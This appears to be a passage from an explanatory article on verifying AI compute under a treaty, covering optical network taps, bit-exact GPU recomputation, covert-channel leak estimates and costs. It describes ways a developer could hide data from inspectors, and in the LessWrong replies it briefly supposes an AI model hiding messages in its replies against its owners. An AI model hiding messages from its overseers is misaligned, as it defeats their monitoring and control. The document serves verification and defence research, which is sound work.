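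Weeks later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the pick includes those that cover the contract. The developer must then supply the original traffic, the manifest entry, the model's weights and the run's settings. These go to an isolated room inside the developer's data centre. The room holds at least three small groups of computers. The developer trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. Each group checks the traffic against the stored hashes, reassembles the request, runs the declared model on it and compares the replies. Screening software then checks whether the rules allowed that model and that use. If all the groups agree, a short verdict leaves the room.

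If the developer can't supply data that matches a hash, it has failed the check. A rerun that produces a different reply needs investigation, since the developer may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the groups of computers disagree with one another, no verdict leaves the room and the parties investigate the disagreement.

As long as the developer must keep the original data, the inspector can also recheck old records with better software. A developer who cheats therefore has to anticipate what future checks might find.

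### Keeping secrets on both sides

Both sides have to trust the splitters and a few other optical parts, but these contain no electronics. An inspector can examine a fused splitter under a microscope, or replace it with a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

The inspector's list of chosen hashes enters the isolated room over a link with an optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction. The sending device also has no light detector, and the receiving device has no laser. The developer watches both ends through splitters, so it would notice any light travelling the wrong way.

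Outgoing data is harder to protect, because the inspector's computer in the room has handled the developer's weights and could leak them. The developer receives a copy of everything this computer sends and compares it with the result from its own computer. This would expose an altered verdict, but a rigged transmitter could still hide information in the timing or wavelength of its light. The developer adds a relay that turns the light into an electrical signal, then back into light, and sends it on at a different time. Since the relay could change the verdict, another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the inspector's computer.

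A small leak remains because a rigged computer could deliberately give the wrong verdict, and the resulting disagreement would carry one bit of information. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree on how many such faults to tolerate before investigating.

The developer's ordinary traffic needs filtering too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for this. Network packets contain fields that computers normally fill with arbitrary numbers, and a developer could choose those numbers to encode a hidden message. The gateway overwrites them with random numbers that neither side controls. To make each number, both sides commit to a number of their own before either reveals it, and the gateway combines the two bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the developer chose 0110 and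 the inspector chose 1010, the result would be 1100. Both sides can use splitters to check that the gateway used the right number.

### Why honest reruns can differ

Checking a reply by repeating the work is only useful if an honest rerun gives the same reply. Often it doesn't, because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

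$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 \rightarrow 100$$

$$100 + (0.4 + 0.4) \rightarrow 101$$

If the computer adds the small numbers to the total one at a time, rounding removes each one, but if it adds them together first, they make 0.8, which is enough to raise the total.

A GPU divides long sums among many parallel circuits, so the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the GPU is handling together. A different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the rest of the reply.

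*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of these seemingly random differences are predictable. The experiments used unmodified versions of two common programs for running language models, on rented NVIDIA GPUs. Repeated runs matched in every bit when the type of chip, software and number of requests were the same. Ten runs on each of seven GPU products showed no variation within a product, and the H100 and H200 matched each other because they have the same arithmetic circuits. The A100, from an earlier generation, gave different results.

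The exceptions were some models whose weights had been compressed to whole numbers. A routine for unpacking those weights let several parts of the GPU add to the same total in whatever order they finished. That order depends on details such as the chip's temperature, so nobody can reproduce it later. Switching to another routine fixed the problem for one of the models.

A developer that avoids such routines needs to record five things:

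| Recorded item | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Type of GPU | Fixes the order of the smallest sums and how the chip approximates some functions |
| Exact weights, as compressed for use | Supplies the numbers in the calculation |
| How the GPUs share the model | Changes which sums each GPU performs |
| Software versions and custom routines | Fixes the order of the larger sums |
| Number of requests handled together | Can make the software choose a different order |

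Only the number of requests changes during normal operation, so the developer has to log one extra whole number per step. In these tests, the contents of the other requests made no difference.

### Repeating a GPU's work without a GPU

The inspector could rerun the work on the same type of GPU, but a Chinese inspector might not trust an American GPU. Cankaya proposes putting a small, trusted computer in charge of a fast, untrusted GPU. The small computer gives the GPU the request but not the developer's claimed result, so a rigged GPU can't simply copy it. But the developer also influences the request and might hide instructions for the GPU in it. Comparing results from chips with different origins would make that harder.

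Ordinary processors can also imitate the GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces each of the GPU's rounding steps and includes a 4-gigabyte table of its answers for one mathematical function. In tests on parts of a model with 4 billion weights, the program matched NVIDIA GPUs exactly in nearly every case. For one part, all 71 million intermediate values matched. The program also reproduced a complete pass through the model.

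The program failed on an H100 with an input of 100 tokens. In one step, 37.9 per cent of the values differed because NVIDIA's software had switched to a proprietary routine that the program did not imitate. The values matched for inputs of 250 tokens or more.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) independently reproduced NVIDIA GPUs' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, for both training and inference. These two successes make exact recomputation look practical for NVIDIA chips, though the programs would need updating for new hardware and software.

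The inspector needs to rerun only a small random sample. As with the earlier spot checks, about 3,000 replies would probably include a false one even if only one in 1,000 were false. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that three server processors could repeat 3,200 typical exchanges in a day. Imitating the GPU's rounding would probably raise the number of processors needed to at least 30. Much longer exchanges and larger samples could require thousands of processors.

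The estimate assumes that the inspector samples 50 batches, each made up of 64 requests that the GPU handled together. If a cheat confined the false replies to a few whole batches, a random sample of 50 batches would have only about a 5 per cent chance of including one of them. The inspector should instead take 3,200 replies, each from a different batch.

Training remains the largest gap. Cankaya tested only inference, and some training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Fixed-order alternatives exist, and DeepSeek uses them to make its training more stable, but nobody in these studies repeated a leading model's training run bit for bit. The imitation program also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading ones, although Cankaya expects that adding them will require no new kinds of arithmetic.

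### Rounding as evidence

Exact recomputation can also reveal that a GPU did more work than its owner declared. If a developer declares a batch of 16 requests but secretly runs 17, the GPU may add numbers in a different order, and a rerun with 16 requests would then not match the original output.

This would not catch every extra request. Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results, and that batch size had no effect when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek has published software that gives the same result for any batch size, which makes recomputation easier but removes this clue. A treaty could require software that preserves the clue.

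The clue also disappears if the inspector accepts approximate matches. When Cankaya reran A100 work on an H100 without imitating the A100's rounding, a falsely reported batch size changed the result barely more than the switch in hardware did.

### How much could still leak?

Taps at the edge of a data centre are meant to stop the results of a forbidden training run from leaving unnoticed, though they can't detect the run itself. If a reply depends entirely on declared inputs and settings, it can't carry the results of undeclared work. The two sides must also fix the random numbers that select among likely words, since a developer that chose them freely could use them to send a message.

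Cankaya and colleagues estimated how much information could escape in other ways:

| Hiding place | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Word choices that an approximate rerun would accept | 40 million bits a second across 200,000 GPUs | Exact recomputation |
| Number of packets sent in each 10-millisecond window | About 19 bits per window on one fast link | A fixed number for each connection |
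| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | An order set by the gateway |
| Replies cut short by fake hardware failures | About 1,000 bits a day | Checks for unusual failure rates |

Among the gaps with estimates, the one left by approximate reruns is by far the most serious. At 40 million bits a second, a developer could send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

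Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* roughly estimates that a well-filtered connection would still leak about 100 bits a second. At that rate, smuggling out the same model would take about 2,500 years. But the leak would still carry about a megabyte a day, enough for the text of a long novel. A secretly trained model could stay in the building and send out research results or military plans. A state could also finish the training, expel the inspectors and use the model openly. The taps would work better against smuggling a model out than against either of these.

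A related design measures the leak instead of demanding an exact match. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, an inspector's device records commitments to encrypted traffic, and the developer shows how well a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output. If that computation gave a token the probability *p*, the usual measure of the information left unexplained is

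$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p} \text{ bits}$$

A token with a 99 per cent probability leaves about 0.015 bits unexplained, while one with a 50 per cent probability leaves a full bit. This approach allows for ordinary rounding differences, but the unexplained bits add up over billions of tokens.

### Cheap at the edge, expensive inside

Tapping the outside connections should cost very little. Cankaya calculates that a group of 256 H100s serving a chatbot sends out about 0.77 gigabits a second, even when the service wraps every token in 250 bytes of formatting. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits a second. Equipment for a hundred times that traffic would cost about $885,000, or roughly 0.01 per cent of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The $885,000 covers materials but not guards, installation or the isolated room.

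Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. The German exchange has installed dozens of devices that record and timestamp traffic so regulators can check what traders did. But those devices have one trusted owner, and a treaty would need a version that two rivals can check.

Nobody in these papers has built the complete system. Cankaya and colleagues tested their gateway only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, and note that other researchers have built comparable filters for 100-gigabit-a-second connections. Those filters make such speeds plausible for the gateway, but they don't show that it would be secure against a state.

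Monitoring training requires taps deeper inside the building, because the GPUs exchange most of their data with one another. Cankaya estimates that tapping the connections to storage would cost 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the data centre's total cost, and that tapping the optical links between GPUs would cost 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. These links carry too much data to record in full, so the inspector would take random samples. Inside racks such as NVIDIA's NVL72, the GPUs communicate over copper, and a passive splitter can't copy those signals. Tapping copper would require help from the equipment makers and at least a year of preparation. Some groups of Google's TPUs contain more than 9,000 chips, so a whole training run could finish inside one group without its data crossing a tap placed between groups.

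### What the building has to guarantee

A hidden cable would bypass the taps, so the design still depends on guards, cameras and inspections. The developer might also send signals by radio, by sound or through the power lines. Cankaya proposes sensors, electrical filters and jamming equipment to keep such channels below about a thousand bits a second, which is much easier than eliminating them. Existing filters for secret facilities are made in small numbers and require a lot of manual work, so a treaty would need versions that factories could produce quickly.

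The isolated room needs stricter protection because the inspector's computers handle the developer's secrets there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room might hold only three racks, so guarding it is more realistic than guarding a whole data centre to the same standard.

The developer must also be able to explain nearly all outgoing traffic. This includes traffic from technicians logging in, as well as temperature and fan-speed readings that a rerun cannot reproduce. Cankaya and colleagues would limit how much of this data may be sent out. How a file is split into packets also varies between runs, so the developer must either store the traffic as sent or use special networking software. Cankaya and colleagues leave open whether explaining all this traffic is practical and how to install and power the taps securely.

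Finally, the parties need an agreed way to investigate mismatches, just as they do for broken seals.

### Replies on LessWrong

Cankaya posted the draft on LessWrong, an online forum. One reader argued that exact recomputation would require every library, compiler and custom routine to behave predictably forever. The reader expected this to slow so much legitimate work that developers would move to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives repeatable results. The reader accepted this for inference but still thought training would be much harder. The experiments support Cankaya on inference but did not cover training.

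Readers also worried about false alarms from the AI systems that would check replies for rule violations. If such a system screened 10,000 replies a day and wrongly flagged one in 100, it would raise about 100 false alarms daily. If one reply in 1,000 really broke the rules, there would be only about ten genuine alarms as well, and inspectors might learn to dismiss every alarm. Checking whether a model is on an approved list doesn't have this problem, because the hashes either match or don't. The design is therefore much better at establishing which model ran than how it was used.

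Another reader asked what would happen if the AI model itself were the adversary. A model working against its owners could hide a message in its replies, and an exact rerun would reproduce the message. The rerun would confirm where the reply came from, but not that it was harmless. The threat of punishment also might not deter a model as it might deter a government.

Training across several data centres would be another difficulty, because the links between them carry huge amounts of data and are hard to guard. Cankaya suggested sampling those links at random, but expects data centres to become large enough that such training is unnecessary. One reader recommended starting with cheaper measurements that distinguish training from inference, using data that cloud companies already collect. These would provide weaker evidence but could prompt an inspection sooner.

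A further objection was that the two sides would at least need a trusted way to track chips, because a government could build a data centre without the other side knowing. Cankaya agreed and regards this as mainly a political problem outside the design.

### A place for attestation

Attestation could supply evidence where taps record little. A GPU training a forbidden model may send almost nothing out of the building, and taps miss the traffic inside a rack linked by copper. The inspector could compare attested records of which program used each GPU, and for how long, with the taps' records and electricity meter readings. Memory challenges could test some of the same claims without relying on a signing key.

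Suppose attested records show a group of GPUs answering customers all day, but the recorded replies account for only 60 per cent of the work those GPUs could have done. The developer would have to explain the rest. A forged attestation might list invented requests, but the tap would have no hashes of the replies. If the developer generated real replies to fill the gap, it would use computing time it wanted for the forbidden model.

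Cankaya's tests included an H100 in confidential mode, and its results matched the imitation program's as closely as ordinary-mode results did. Confidential mode did not interfere with recomputation, at least in that test.

However, confidential computing could interfere with access to the original data. If only a protected machine holds the encryption keys, the developer may be unable to read its customers' traffic and so can't supply it to the isolated room. Services like WhatsApp's Private Processing promise users that the company can't read their messages. Cankaya lists encrypted traffic as an unsolved problem and expects it to become more common as NVIDIA extends confidential computing. The protected software could keep an encrypted copy for inspectors, but the company would then have to tell its users that somebody might examine their messages.

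The taps could use attestation too. They sign their hashes, so the inspector needs to know that the signature came from the right device running the right logic. The inspector would choose the hardware and specify what it does, much as a cloud customer chooses the software it sends to a rented machine. But the tap would still sit in the developer's building, so somebody would have to watch it in case someone opened it and took its signing key.
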